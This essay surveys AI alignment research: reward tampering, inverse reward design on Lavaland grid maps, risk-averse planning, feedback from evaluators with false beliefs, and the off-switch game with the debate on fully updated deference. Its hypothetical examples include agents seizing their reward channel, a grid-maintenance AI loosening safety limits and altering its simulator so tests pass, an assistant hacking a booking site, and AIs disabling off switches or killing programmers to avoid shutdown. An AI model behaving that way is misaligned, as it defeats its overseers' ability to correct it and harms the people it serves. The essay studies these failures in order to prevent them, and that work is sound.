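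This agent never learns which model is right, so it maximises the average of the rewards they predict, weighted by each model's probability. Rewards can't exceed 1, so neither model can dominate the average by predicting enormous rewards. If the agent is capable enough, it can get nearly the maximum reward under both models. It would put a card with a 1 in front of the camera and guard it, while also devoting vast resources to raising the number on the box. Since that number accurately measures how good the world is, people would do well.

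The counterfactual agent that learns what its rewards would have been under a safe default policy has a similar advantage. That policy presumably never covers the camera, so the evidence it would have produced can't favour the proximal model. Rohin Shah and colleagues designed an agent that infers people's goals from the state of the world when the agent was first switched on. The agent can keep learning about that state but can't change it.

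Cohen considers these designs promising but points out that they limit what the agent can learn about its goal. Many developers will want an agent that keeps learning unless they have a good reason to give that up. The reassuring result with two models also depends on the box being accurate and the agent being able to satisfy both models. If the box is unreliable, or the agent lacks the resources for both projects, the agent might have to choose between them.

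### Does training by reward produce an agent that wants reward?

Alex Turner's objection comes at an earlier stage. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that these usually have nothing to do with reward. Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is probably processing information about rubbish and bins then, so the training strengthens its tendency to recognise rubbish and put it away. Later the robot may learn that the button controls its training. But if it cares about rubbish, it has a reason not to press the button, because that could make it care about pressing buttons instead.

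Turner argues that selecting for high reward need not favour agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the robot gets a reward exactly when it reaches a red object, a robot that wants red objects will do as well in training as one that wants reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for having descendants, yet most people don't make all their decisions with that aim. Turner accepts that AIXI, the idealised reward maximiser, would seize its reward, but doubts that real training leads towards anything like AIXI.

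Cohen treats this as a denial of the first assumption, because Turner's agent can obtain reward without forming hypotheses about where it comes from. Cohen accepts that an agent could become superhuman at chess by trying only to win. But to do well at a series of unfamiliar video games, played 50 times each, an agent must use the early rounds of each game to work out what produces the score and the later rounds to produce more of it. Cohen argues that an agent that succeeds across many kinds of task must be able to pursue reward deliberately, and that it would find the same strategy useful elsewhere.

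Cohen also rejects the comparison with humans. People have innate desires that they didn't learn from reward, so it's no surprise that they don't pursue reward at all costs. Evolution is slow and responds only to what really happens, and sperm banks are too recent for it to have adapted people to them. A training algorithm with a model of the world could test an agent in imagined situations of this kind and correct it much faster.

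These answers don't fully address Turner's objection. A player can study how a game awards points without wanting to forge a score. The video-game example shows that a capable agent must sometimes learn what produces reward, but not that it would sacrifice its other goals to get it. Turner's account of how training works also doesn't depend on people being pure reinforcement learners.

Cohen adds in the interview that an agent which "just wants to win at chess" behaves like one that is certain reward comes only from winning. In these terms, Turner's robot violates the third assumption because it is enormously biased towards one explanation of its reward. The two sides still disagree about whether ordinary training reliably produces such a bias, and neither offers an experiment that settles it.

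Turner and Cohen also have different agents in mind. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without using a model of the world to plan. Cohen's argument is about agents that plan and keep learning about their goal from incoming signals. An agent that treats reward as evidence does both by design, so Turner's objection is less reassuring for its designers than for people who train ordinary policies.

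### The authors' view of the remedies

Cohen and colleagues review five remedies: inverse reinforcement learning, myopia, quantilisation, risk aversion and imitation learning. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent observes what people do, infers their goal and pursues it. This evidence also reaches the agent through a physical device. The agent could therefore infer that people's goal is to have human-like actions entered into its computer, and take over the computer to make sure those entries continue. Cohen thinks an agent is somewhat more likely to dismiss this hypothesis than the one about the camera, but that the problem is essentially the same.

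A myopic agent cares only about its next few rewards, which makes N small in the calculation above, so the test isn't worth running. Cohen thinks an agent that plans only an hour ahead would have trouble taking over the world. However, if it can break the clock that ends the hour, the designers have to consider how long that would take. Cohen has also proposed sealing the agent and its human operator in a room and ending the agent's task before the door opens. The fifth assumption would then fail, because the agent could not affect the outside world before its task ended. The agent could still learn from earlier sessions, but people outside could use only what the operator understood and brought out.

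Quantilisation and risk aversion both violate the second assumption, because the agent doesn't necessarily take the action with the highest expected reward, even when that action is an informative test. Cohen favours a pessimistic agent that can turn to a human mentor. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proves that a method similar to quantilisation has a weakness in new situations, and quantilisation shares it. Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model with the similar method and found evidence that the weakness could matter in practice.

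Cohen would prefer developers to use imitation learning, which trains a system to predict and copy what a person would do. No human has ever taken over the world, so a system that did so would be making an obvious mistake about how people behave. Cohen and Hutter defend this view against six objections in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. The method's main drawback is that it offers no clear way to outperform people, which many developers want an agent to do.

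## A delivery robot that meets lava

Even when every sensor works and nobody tampers with anything, reward can mislead an agent that ends up somewhere its designers didn't have in mind when they wrote the reward function. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer who wants a robot to drive to a target, perhaps to deliver a parcel. She expects it to meet only grass and dirt, so she writes a reward function that favours arriving quickly and keeping off the grass. This function is a proxy reward, a stand-in for everything she wants. It has no penalty for lava, so if the robot comes to a strip of lava and optimises only that function, it may drive straight in.

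### Reading the proxy in context

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues want the robot to treat Alice's reward function as evidence about her goal. The robot gets the whole function before it sets off, whereas the chess player received one reward at a time. To interpret the function, the robot has to consider where Alice expected it to drive. People interpret speech in a similar way. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so.

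The method, called inverse reward design, assumes that designers are more likely to choose a proxy if it leads to behaviour with higher true reward in the training environment. This implies nothing about how the proxy will perform in other environments.

To put this in mathematical form, let φ(ξ) list the features of a route ξ, such as how many squares of dirt, grass and lava it crosses. A reward function is a list of weights w, one for each feature, and the reward for a route is w · φ(ξ), which multiplies each count by its weight and adds up the results. Let p be the proxy that Alice wrote, M her training map, and F(p) the average feature counts of a robot that follows p on that map. If her true weights are w, the probability that she writes p is

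P(p | w, M) = exp(β w · F(p)) / Z(w)

where Z(w) is the sum of exp(β w · F(q)) over every proxy q she might have written. The number β measures how good a designer she is. If β is 0, she picks a proxy at random, and if it is large, she almost always picks the best one. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

P(w | p, M) ∝ P(w) exp(β w · F(p)) / Z(w)

Suppose Alice's map offers a path of five dirt squares or a shortcut across three grass squares. Each dirt square has a reward of −1, and the robot assigns equal probability to each grass square having a reward of −3 or −1. Alice could write a proxy that sends the robot along the dirt or one that sends it across the grass, and she writes the first. With β = 0.5, she would write the dirt proxy 88% of the time if the grass reward is −3 and 27% of the time if it is −1. The probability that the grass reward is −3 therefore rises from 50% to 77%. With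 β = 2, it would rise to 98%.

The robot learns nothing about lava from this, however much it trusts Alice. No route on her map crosses lava, so the lava count is zero for every proxy, and the weight on lava has no effect on the likelihood. If the robot began with a 30% probability that lava is harmful, that probability stays the same, provided its prior treats lava and grass as unrelated.

Z(w) is hard to calculate because the robot has to solve a planning problem for every proxy Alice might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One uses a random sample of proxies. In the other, the robot works out how it would drive on the training map under Alice's proxy, then infers her goal as if it had watched her drive that way β times.

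### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on grid maps they call Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map was 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They compared two kinds of robot: those that inferred Alice's goal and planned cautiously, and one that maximised her proxy. For each robot, they measured the share of runs in which it entered a lava square.

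| Condition | What the robot senses | How the proxy can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | The type of every square, including lava | Alice's proxy has an arbitrary weight on lava |
| Reward hacking | Readings from two sensors, which always agree in training | Lava looks like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per square, with no label for its type | Alice fitted her proxy to 1,000 examples, none of them lava |
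| Classifier | A label of dirt, grass or target | The classifier has to give lava one of these labels |

The cautious robots reliably avoided the lava in the first two conditions, and results with raw observations were about the same. The robot had no way to recognise lava there, but many reward functions fitted Alice's choice as well as her own did and also penalised squares like these. The classifier condition was much harder for every robot. The classifier had a fair chance of labelling at least one lava square on the map "target", and its labels also made it harder for the robot to work out where it should be uncertain.

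These results support the idea, but the comparison has gaps. A robot that never left its starting square would have scored perfectly, because the measure counted only lava. The experiment also didn't include a robot that inferred Alice's goal but planned without caution, so it can't separate the effect of inference from that of cautious planning.

### Why uncertainty alone doesn't make a robot careful

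Suppose the direct path crosses the lava and has a penalty of 5, while a detour has a penalty of 9. The robot assigns a 30% probability to the lava adding a further penalty of 10. The expected penalty of the direct path is 5 + 0.3 × 10 = 8, so a robot that minimises expected penalty drives across the lava.

It does so because the expected reward of a route depends only on the average weights:

E[w · φ(ξ)] = E[w] · φ(ξ)

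A robot that was certain the lava carried a penalty of 3 would behave the same way. If the robot thinks lava is equally likely to be good or bad by the same amount, the average weight is zero and the robot treats lava as harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that planning this way ignores the uncertainty they had worked hard to obtain. Dewey's value learner also maximises an expected value, so it would cross the lava too.

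An expected-value planner can be cautious. If the robot assigned the same 30% probability to the lava costing 1,000, the direct path would have an expected cost of 305 and the robot would take the detour. With the original numbers, someone who trusted them could defend crossing, because it saves 1 on average. But a mistake about the goal doesn't average out over many trips as ordinary bad luck does, because if lava is harmful, it is harmful every time. Over 100 trips, the detour costs 900, while the direct path costs 500 with a probability of 70% and 1,500 with a probability of 30%. Every other robot with the same proxy and prior would make the same mistake.

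Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use risk-averse planning. The robot samples candidate goals from its posterior, scores each route under the candidate least favourable to it, and takes the route with the highest score. The direct path could score −15 and the detour scores −9 whatever the lava is like, so the robot takes the detour.

A milder rule subtracts a multiple of the standard deviation from the average reward. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates this with a robot that knows the reward of every tile in a small grid except one on the shortcut to its goal. The robot's prior for that tile has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 10. It watches one demonstration, which doesn't settle whether the shortcut is worth taking. On average reward, the shortcut is worth 8.0 and the detour 5.2, so the robot takes the shortcut. Subtracting two standard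 deviations lowers the shortcut's value to 2.7, and the robot takes the detour.

### Worst compared with what?

Unlike expected-value planning, worst-case planning can be affected by adding a constant to every route's score under one candidate goal. The constant doesn't change which routes that goal favours, but it can change which candidate goal gives a route its lowest score.

| Candidate goal | Direct path | Detour |
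|---|---|---|
| Lava is harmless | −5 | −9 |
| Lava costs 10 | −15 | −9 |
| Lava costs 10, with 20 added to every route | 5 | 11 |

In the first two rows, the worst scores are −15 for the direct path and −9 for the detour, so the robot takes the detour. If the third row replaces the second, the worst scores are −5 for the direct path and −9 for the detour, so the robot drives across the lava. The detour scores 6 points higher than the direct path in both the second and third rows, so this replacement doesn't change Alice's possible goals.

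The robot therefore needs a common reference point that scores the same under every candidate goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried the robot's starting state, its average behaviour in training, and a measure of how much reward is available overall under each candidate. Average training behaviour worked best in a preliminary comparison. They suspect this was because the test maps were so similar to the training map, and they expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

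They also compared two ways of choosing the worst case. The robot can pick one unfavourable candidate for the whole route or a separate one for each step. Suppose one candidate gives lava a penalty of 10 and ice none, and another does the reverse. A route that crosses one square of each has a worst-case penalty of 10 under the first method and 20 under the second. The step-by-step method is more pessimistic than any single candidate, but it kept the robot safe more reliably. The robot's sample only needs to include a candidate that penalises lava and a candidate that penalises ice, and no single candidate has to penalise both.

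### The price of caution

A worst-case planner ignores how likely the worst case is. If the chance that lava is harmful were 0.1%, the direct path would have an expected penalty of 5.01, but the robot would still take the detour, with a penalty of 9, as long as its sample included the harmful candidate. The robot would also avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example.

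*Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2026) measures a similar trade-off in a grid where the agent's task is to explore as evenly as possible and some squares are difficult terrain. The most cautious policy had a worst cost of 0.48, compared with 0.93 for the least cautious. But its average cost was higher, at 0.30 compared with 0.167, because it headed for a corner to avoid the difficult squares and so explored less. Unlike that agent, which was unsure how its actions would turn out, Alice's robot is unsure what she wants, but both give up average performance for protection against the worst case.

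A robot can become so cautious that it doesn't act at all. If its reference point is the starting state, staying there scores 0 under every candidate goal. After a heavy snowfall, every route might look unfamiliar and score below 0 under at least one candidate goal, so the robot would stay where it was. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider this inaction desirable when the robot has little idea what its designer would want.

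In an emergency, staying put may be the wrong reference point, because scoring inaction as 0 hides the harm it can do. Suppose the detour is closed, and the robot can't tell whether its parcel is ordinary, with a delivery worth 12, or urgent medicine, worth 32. Crossing the lava costs 5 or 15, as before. With staying put as the reference point, the worst case for crossing is an ordinary parcel and harmful lava, which gives 12 − 15 = −3. Staying scores 0, so the robot stays. If the reference point is instead a parcel that has already arrived, the worst case for crossing is −15, while the worst case for staying is that the medicine never arrives, at −32, so the robot crosses.

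Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be essential, because caution doesn't help the robot distinguish lava from gold.

### When the robot misjudges its designer

The robot is unsure about lava because it knows that Alice's training map had none. Suppose it wrongly believes that she tested it on a map with this same strip of lava and detour, and that she considered both a proxy that penalises lava and one that doesn't. With β = 0.5, a designer who knew that lava was harmful would leave out the penalty only 5% of the time, while one who knew it was harmless would leave it out 88% of the time. The robot's probability that lava is harmful therefore falls from 30% to about 2%. Worst-case planning offers little protection, because 63% of the time a sample of 20 candidate goals would include none in which lava is harmful.

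The robot also has to know which proxies Alice could have written and how she expected a robot to act on them, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) makes explicit. If her software had no setting for lava, the missing penalty isn't evidence of what she wants, but a robot that thinks she had the option would read it as approval. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies mistakes of this kind. In its example, a shopper buys a product in flashy packaging because they couldn't properly evaluate a cheaper one, and a robot that doesn't realise this concludes that they like flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot mistakes someone's feedback for the worst they could have given, and updates strongly towards the opposite of what they want. Some of these mistakes do much less damage than others, so designers may be able to make a robot err in the safer direction.

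The same applies to β. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* paired demonstrators of varying skill with robots that assumed the wrong level of skill. The robots generally did better when they slightly underestimated the demonstrator's skill than when they overestimated it. With very few demonstrations, they did best when they underestimated it.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging result and one reassuring one about how errors in a robot's model of a person affect the reward it infers. The discouraging result is that, whatever behaviour the robot has observed, even a very small error in the model could lead to a very large error in the inferred reward for some possible person. But the proof relies on a hypothetical person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the actions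 the robot observed.

The reassuring theorem excludes such people. Roughly, it assumes that if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes them switch to vanilla. Under this assumption, the average squared error in the inferred weights is at most a constant times the average error in the robot's model of the person, so the bound tightens as the model improves. Hong and colleagues found this pattern with simulated biases and with data from ten people playing the game Lunar Lander, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash.

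The theorem wouldn't reassure Alice about lava, though, because it assumes that the person's behaviour identifies the true weights, and nothing Alice did on her map identifies the weight on lava. It also limits the error in the weights but not the resulting harm, and Hong and colleagues point out that some environments greatly amplify a small difference between the inferred and true rewards.

The default model in this field assumes that a person usually picks the better option and makes mistakes at random. *Human irrationality* (2021) finds that using this model for someone with a systematic bias can do far more damage than the bias itself. In one example, a person who plans only a few steps ahead heads for a nearby reward without considering a better one further away. A robot that assumes the person considered both concludes that the distant reward can't be much better.

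### Ratings based on false beliefs

People can also give misleading feedback because they don't know what the agent did. Anca Dragan, who helped develop inverse reward design, gives an example in the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024). A user asks an AI system to book a table at a full restaurant. The system hacks the booking site and puts the user's name on someone else's reservation. The user sees the reservation and gives a thumbs up, which rewards the hacking.

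Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest interpreting feedback as a judgment of what the evaluator believed had happened. In an early experiment they cite, people watched video of a simulated robot hand and sometimes thought it was holding a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. A system that accounted for this false belief could treat a good rating as evidence that people want the hand to hold the ball.

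Lang and Forré assume that people judge behaviour by its features, such as whether a piece of code is valid or has a security flaw. A rating is the sum of the features' values, each weighted by how strongly the evaluator believes the feature is present. The true value is the same sum calculated with the features that are actually present.

Suppose an evaluator rates a valid piece of code 4 without noticing its security flaw. The system can infer that validity is worth 4, but any value for a flaw fits the rating, even a positive one, just as any weight on lava fits Alice's proxy. The evaluator then looks at other valid code, notices a flaw in it, and rates it −2. A flaw must therefore be worth −6, and the system can work out that the first piece of code was also worth −2, not 4.

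Evaluators can therefore miss a problem in some cases as long as they notice it in others and the system can distinguish the two kinds of case. Lang and Forré prove more generally that feedback is enough to recover the true values if every combination of features that can really occur is a weighted sum of combinations that evaluators believed they saw. A system that always hides its hacking from everyone would not meet this condition.

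The system also needs to know what the evaluator believed, which is difficult. Lang and Forré prove that an approximate model of those beliefs is enough if it can represent everything the true one can and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one with a capable language model's internal representations as the features. Using an earlier version of the same model, or prompting it to think like a typical evaluator, might then reproduce the evaluator's blind spots. They haven't tested this, and they call imitating people's beliefs the most speculative part of the proposal.

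Dragan still thinks it is essential that a system stay uncertain about the reward. For example, if a few emojis or a little persuasion earn approval in training, an uncertain system wouldn't conclude that people want a lot of either. But Dragan adds that uncertainty doesn't correct systematically biased feedback, such as ratings from users who never notice the hacked reservations.

Dragan's worries have also changed since the lava example. Around 2015, the fear was that a robot told to clean a room might knock down a house of cards because it didn't know that people would mind. Current language models know that people would mind, and presumably know about lava too. Dragan now worries that developers have no reliable way to turn this knowledge into the goal a system pursues. A system that pursues its goal despite knowing that people would object also has a reason to hide what it is doing.

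### How much information a safe proxy needs

Alice forgot one kind of terrain, but a very capable agent could bring about a vast range of outcomes that its designers never thought about. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* shows that optimising a flawed proxy weakly can be beneficial, and it also proves a result about optimising one strongly. The result applies to agents with a fixed reward function that scores outcomes, however the designers produced it.

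The paper defines catastrophe by comparing two agents that have no information about what people want. One is a humanoid robot that moves at random, so it falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The other is a superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward function. It might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable, with a true reward close to zero. A catastrophe is any performance below a threshold V, which lies between the performances of these two agents.

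To stay above the threshold, a proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

(1/a) × [V log₂(V/v) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − v))]

Here v is roughly the true reward from maximising a random reward function, plus an allowance for how much that reward varies, and a is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about the easiest outcome to reach if it tried. The bracketed term grows as safe outcomes become rarer. Dividing by a makes the requirement much larger because many safe outcomes will turn out to be impossible, so the proxy has to identify many alternatives.

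The paper's example is an AI that maintains the software for an electricity grid and earns reward for few outages and passing safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. Designers could fix either problem once they knew about it, but there are too many possible problems to list in advance. The paper estimates that describing one outcome could take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

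The theorem doesn't establish those figures. With V = 0.5, v = 0.01 and a = 10⁻⁹, the bound is about 2.3 billion bits, or roughly 290 megabytes, which designers could easily supply. For the part in brackets to reach a terabyte, v would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. Whether a safe proxy is feasible therefore depends on how rare safe outcomes are, which is hard to estimate for any real system.

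The theorem also assumes that the true reward of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, as if every outcome were a new kind of lava. A second theorem allows for known groups of outcomes, where every outcome in a group has the same reward. The paper argues that this would help little, but it assumes that all outcomes in a group are equally easy to reach. A broad group such as "the grid keeps running safely" might contain an outcome that is achievable in almost any circumstances, which would make the bound far smaller.

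If the assumptions hold, inferring the goal from a proxy doesn't avoid the problem. An expected-value planner acts on a fixed average reward function, which is the kind of proxy the proof begins with. Worst-case planning, which scores every outcome by its least favourable candidate goal, also produces a fixed reward function, so it helps only if the agent can fall back on a harmless default, such as staying where it is. The theorem doesn't cover an agent whose designers keep correcting its objective as it acts. The paper suggests these corrections as a way to reduce the risk without limiting the agent's abilities, but leaves open when they would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

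## A robot with an off switch

The theorem about catastrophic proxies doesn't cover an agent whose designers keep correcting its objective. Correction works only if the agent allows it, and an agent with a fixed goal usually has a reason not to because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether a robot that is unsure what people want would leave its off switch working.

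### A goal that only one player knows

The off-switch game is a small example of an assistance game. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, Dylan Hadfield-Menell described an assistance game as having two players, a person and an AI system, who share a goal. The person knows the goal, and the system has to learn it by interacting with the person.

Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, define the game formally. At each step the world is in a state s. The human takes an action aᴴ, and the robot sees it and responds with an action aᴿ. Both then earn the same reward, R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), where θ represents the human's goal. The robot starts with a prior over θ and updates it after each human action. The human knows this prior too. Both players try to maximize the total reward over the game. Because the human knows that the robot is learning, they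 can choose actions that teach it as well as actions that get the job done.

Scott Alexander's essay *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) illustrates the idea with a babysitting robot that is programmed to take the children to the park on Saturdays. One Saturday the park is on fire, and their mother barricades the door and screams at the robot to stop. A robot with a fixed goal tries to get past her. In an assistance game, the robot treats her behaviour as evidence that she doesn't want the trip, and stays at home.

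Assistance games are hard to solve because the robot has to plan over everything it might come to believe. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero as the first scalable approach. The system helped with building tasks in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

### Act, stop or wait

In the off-switch game, the robot is considering a single action worth U to the human, but it doesn't know U. It can act at once, bypassing the switch, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead, which yields U, or switch it off, which yields 0.

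Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits and the human allows the action only when it is good, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot therefore prefers to let the human decide whether to switch it off.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this for any beliefs the robot might have about U. If the human is rational, waiting beats the robot's best alternative by

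min{ P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0] }

The first term is what the robot would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting. In the example they are 6 and 4, so waiting is better by 4. The advantage is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is almost certain which.

The result depends on the human's decision carrying information about U. If lightning had a 50% chance of switching the robot off, waiting to see whether it struck would be worth only half of 2, so the robot would do better to act. An earlier model by Nate Soares and colleagues in effect treated the human's decision like the lightning, as carrying no information about U. At best, they could make their agent indifferent to the switch.

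People also make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This exceeds 2 as long as e is below 0.4. The robot can tolerate a fairly unreliable human because it is so uncertain itself.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a model in which people err more when less is at stake. The human approves an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/t)), where a larger t means the person makes more errors. With t = 5, the human makes the wrong decision 12% of the time when the action is worth 10 or −10, and 45% of the time when it is worth 1 or −1. But some people are unreliable even when a lot is at stake. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't show the toddler an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler can't judge whether the car is doing it correctly.

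In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most valuable to customers when its uncertainty matched what the evidence supported. Designers might want to add more uncertainty so that the robot always waits. Doing so strengthened its incentive to wait but made it less valuable. The loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from, because a more uncertain robot was worse at picking one to propose.

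The game also assumes that nothing is lost by waiting, which is rarely true in an emergency. Even if the human never makes mistakes, the robot in the example should wait only if the delay lowers the payoff by less than 4.

### When there is little left to learn

Now suppose the robot has watched people for a long time and is 99% sure that its action is good. Acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10e, so the robot waits only if the human's error rate, e, is below 0.01. When gains and losses are equal, a robot that favours acting waits only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. This robot would therefore do worse by waiting for a person who makes one mistake in 20, although the first robot would do better.

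| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting | Robot waits if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10e | 0.40 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 − 10e | 0.10 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10e | 0.01 |
| 99%, but a bad action costs 500 | 4.9 | 9.9 − 14.9e | 0.34 |

The last row shows that the size of a possible loss matters as well as the robot's confidence. A robot that sees a small chance of a very large loss still has good reason to wait, provided it knows how large the loss could be.

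Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection to relying on uncertainty starts from the shrinking threshold in the first three rows. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that an AI defers only while people know something about its goal that it doesn't. Once it has learned all it can from them, it has no reason to let them decide.

The AI may also resist before it has learned anything, because it can foresee that it will learn. Take the robot that is 60% sure, and suppose the human errs 5% of the time. Waiting is worth 6 − 0.5 = 5.5. But if the robot could disable the switch, study people until it could judge the action with 99% accuracy, and then decide, it would get 6 − 0.1 = 5.9. The original game doesn't include this option. As *The Veto Variable* points out, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that a robot with another source of the same information might prefer to disable the switch,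 learn, and then decide.

Arbital's example has three candidate utility functions. The AI has begun to pursue the first when it sees its programmers heading for the shutdown button and infers that the first is wrong. The second and third are now equally likely. A compromise between them would score 40 out of 100 whichever is right. People working without the AI are less capable but know which function is right, so they would score 60. If these are the only options, the AI allows the shutdown. But if it can avoid the shutdown, find out which function is right and pursue that one, it might score close to 100.

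Arbital explains why one attempted remedy, making the AI believe that it can't learn any more about its goal, fails. The AI defers because it expects people to act on the right goal, and if they do, it can learn the goal by watching them. If it believes that nothing people do is evidence about the goal, it has no reason to defer to them. It will maximise the average of its remaining candidate goals, as if that average were a fixed goal.

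The AI seems to need to expect its own reasoning about its goal to go wrong, even after it has taken that expectation into account. Arbital compares this to Death in Damascus, a puzzle in which Death, an excellent predictor, has told you that you will die in whichever of two cities you choose. Decision theorists disagree about how to reason in such cases, and nobody has turned the comparison into a working design.

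### The right goal, or the best of the wrong ones

An AI that stops deferring isn't necessarily dangerous. Suppose the robot is 99% confident that each action is good, that confidence is well founded, and a person who errs 5% of the time decides whether to stop the action. Out of 1,000 such actions, the person would stop about 50 good ones and about 10 bad ones. If stopping a good action does as much harm as allowing a bad one, the person is better off if the robot ignores the switch.

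The danger arises when the right goal was never among the robot's hypotheses. Under Bayes' rule, a hypothesis that starts at zero probability stays at zero whatever the robot observes. The robot can still become 99% sure of a wrong goal, and the same calculation then leads it to ignore people who are right to stop it. It can't distinguish this confidence from justified confidence, because it has no hypothesis under which the people at the switch are right.

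Astral Codex Ten gives a deliberately absurd example in which an AI thinks that people want the universe full of blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When its horrified programmers try to shut it down, it asks them their favourite colour. They say red, so it kills them and makes red paperclips. The AI was uncertain at the start and learned something true about what people want, but neither helped the programmers.

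Defenders of uncertainty reply that this is a problem with the prior and not with deference. An AI that resists shutdown because it expects to serve people better by continuing will usually be right, if the true goal is among its hypotheses and its other beliefs are accurate. If it is wrong, then either its prior left something out or its beliefs are badly calibrated, and almost any approach to alignment would suffer from faults like these. Bad calibration is a real worry, because competition may favour systems that act effectively over systems that know what they don't know, but that objection would need a separate argument.

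In theory, a prior can include the true goal by giving some probability to every goal that a computer program could express, but reasoning with such a prior may be hopelessly difficult in practice. Including the true goal is not enough if the AI misunderstands how people's behaviour relates to that goal, like the robot that misread a human in the bathroom.

This reply is correct, but it undermines the main reason for wanting an off switch, which is that people expect to make mistakes when they specify the goal. A switch that works only if the designers chose a good enough prior can't protect them from a bad one. And if they did have a prior that reliably led to the right goal, they could update it in a less powerful system and inspect the result before letting any system act on it.

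Russell and Yudkowsky argued about this in an exchange that Astral Codex Ten published. Russell objected that the paperclip story needs a prior that nobody should use, one that gives zero probability to everything except a few terrible goals. He said a sensible AI would start with a weak prior, act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops exploring when further evidence is no longer worth collecting, which happens before it is certain, and then acts on the average of the goals it still considers possible. He expects this average to be far from human values for any rule people now know how to write.

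Russell also considered a prior that excludes the true goal but includes one so close that pursuing it would give people 99.9% of the value they could have had. That would probably still be much better than they could do without the AI. This is a fair point about goals with similar results, but the delivery robot's proxy could lead to terrible results even though all it lacked was a penalty for lava.

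Russell's objection to the plan to avoid shutdown and keep learning is that staying switched on is itself an action people might object to, for instance if the AI is blocking a railway line. Unless the AI is sure that staying on is harmless, it should ask about that too. In the worked example, his argument holds as long as people judge the harm better than the AI does, so the same threshold applies as before.

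Alexander didn't pick a winner, but said the answer depends on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human goals that nobody can correct. Russell's argument works unless that can happen, in which case Yudkowsky's does. An AI could escape such a model in at least one way. If it thought there was a one-in-a-billion chance that sensible, frightened people would try to shut it down, and they then did, it could conclude that its list of hypotheses was incomplete and look for new ones. Ordinary Bayesian updating only shifts probability among hypotheses already on the list, so designers would have to add the ability to extend the list.

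### Uncertain robots that still don't wait

The dispute so far is about what happens after the robot has learned a lot. Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that a robot might not defer even while it is uncertain.

The proof that waiting is worthwhile resembles the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average. Good's theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Neth doubts both assumptions. Exact updating takes too much computation for large problems, and a sensible agent should allow for faults in its own reasoning. Agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes sometimes prefer not to learn, because the evidence might mislead them.

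This conflicts with the worst-case planning that kept the delivery robot off the lava. In the off-switch game, the worst case is that the action is bad, which makes waiting worth −10e and switching off worth 0. If there is any chance of human error, a worst-case planner will switch itself off without asking. Like the delivery robot after heavy snow, it would do nothing, even in an emergency.

Neth's other reason is that the human's answer may be misleading. People lie, deceive themselves and mishear questions. In an example adapted from Russell, a robot called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90, so booking is worth 40 on average. If Alice's answer is always accurate, she approves 90% of the time and the bookings she approves are worth 45 on average, so asking is worth 40.5. If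 her answer is misleading with probability e, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, so Rob books without asking once e exceeds about 1.2%.

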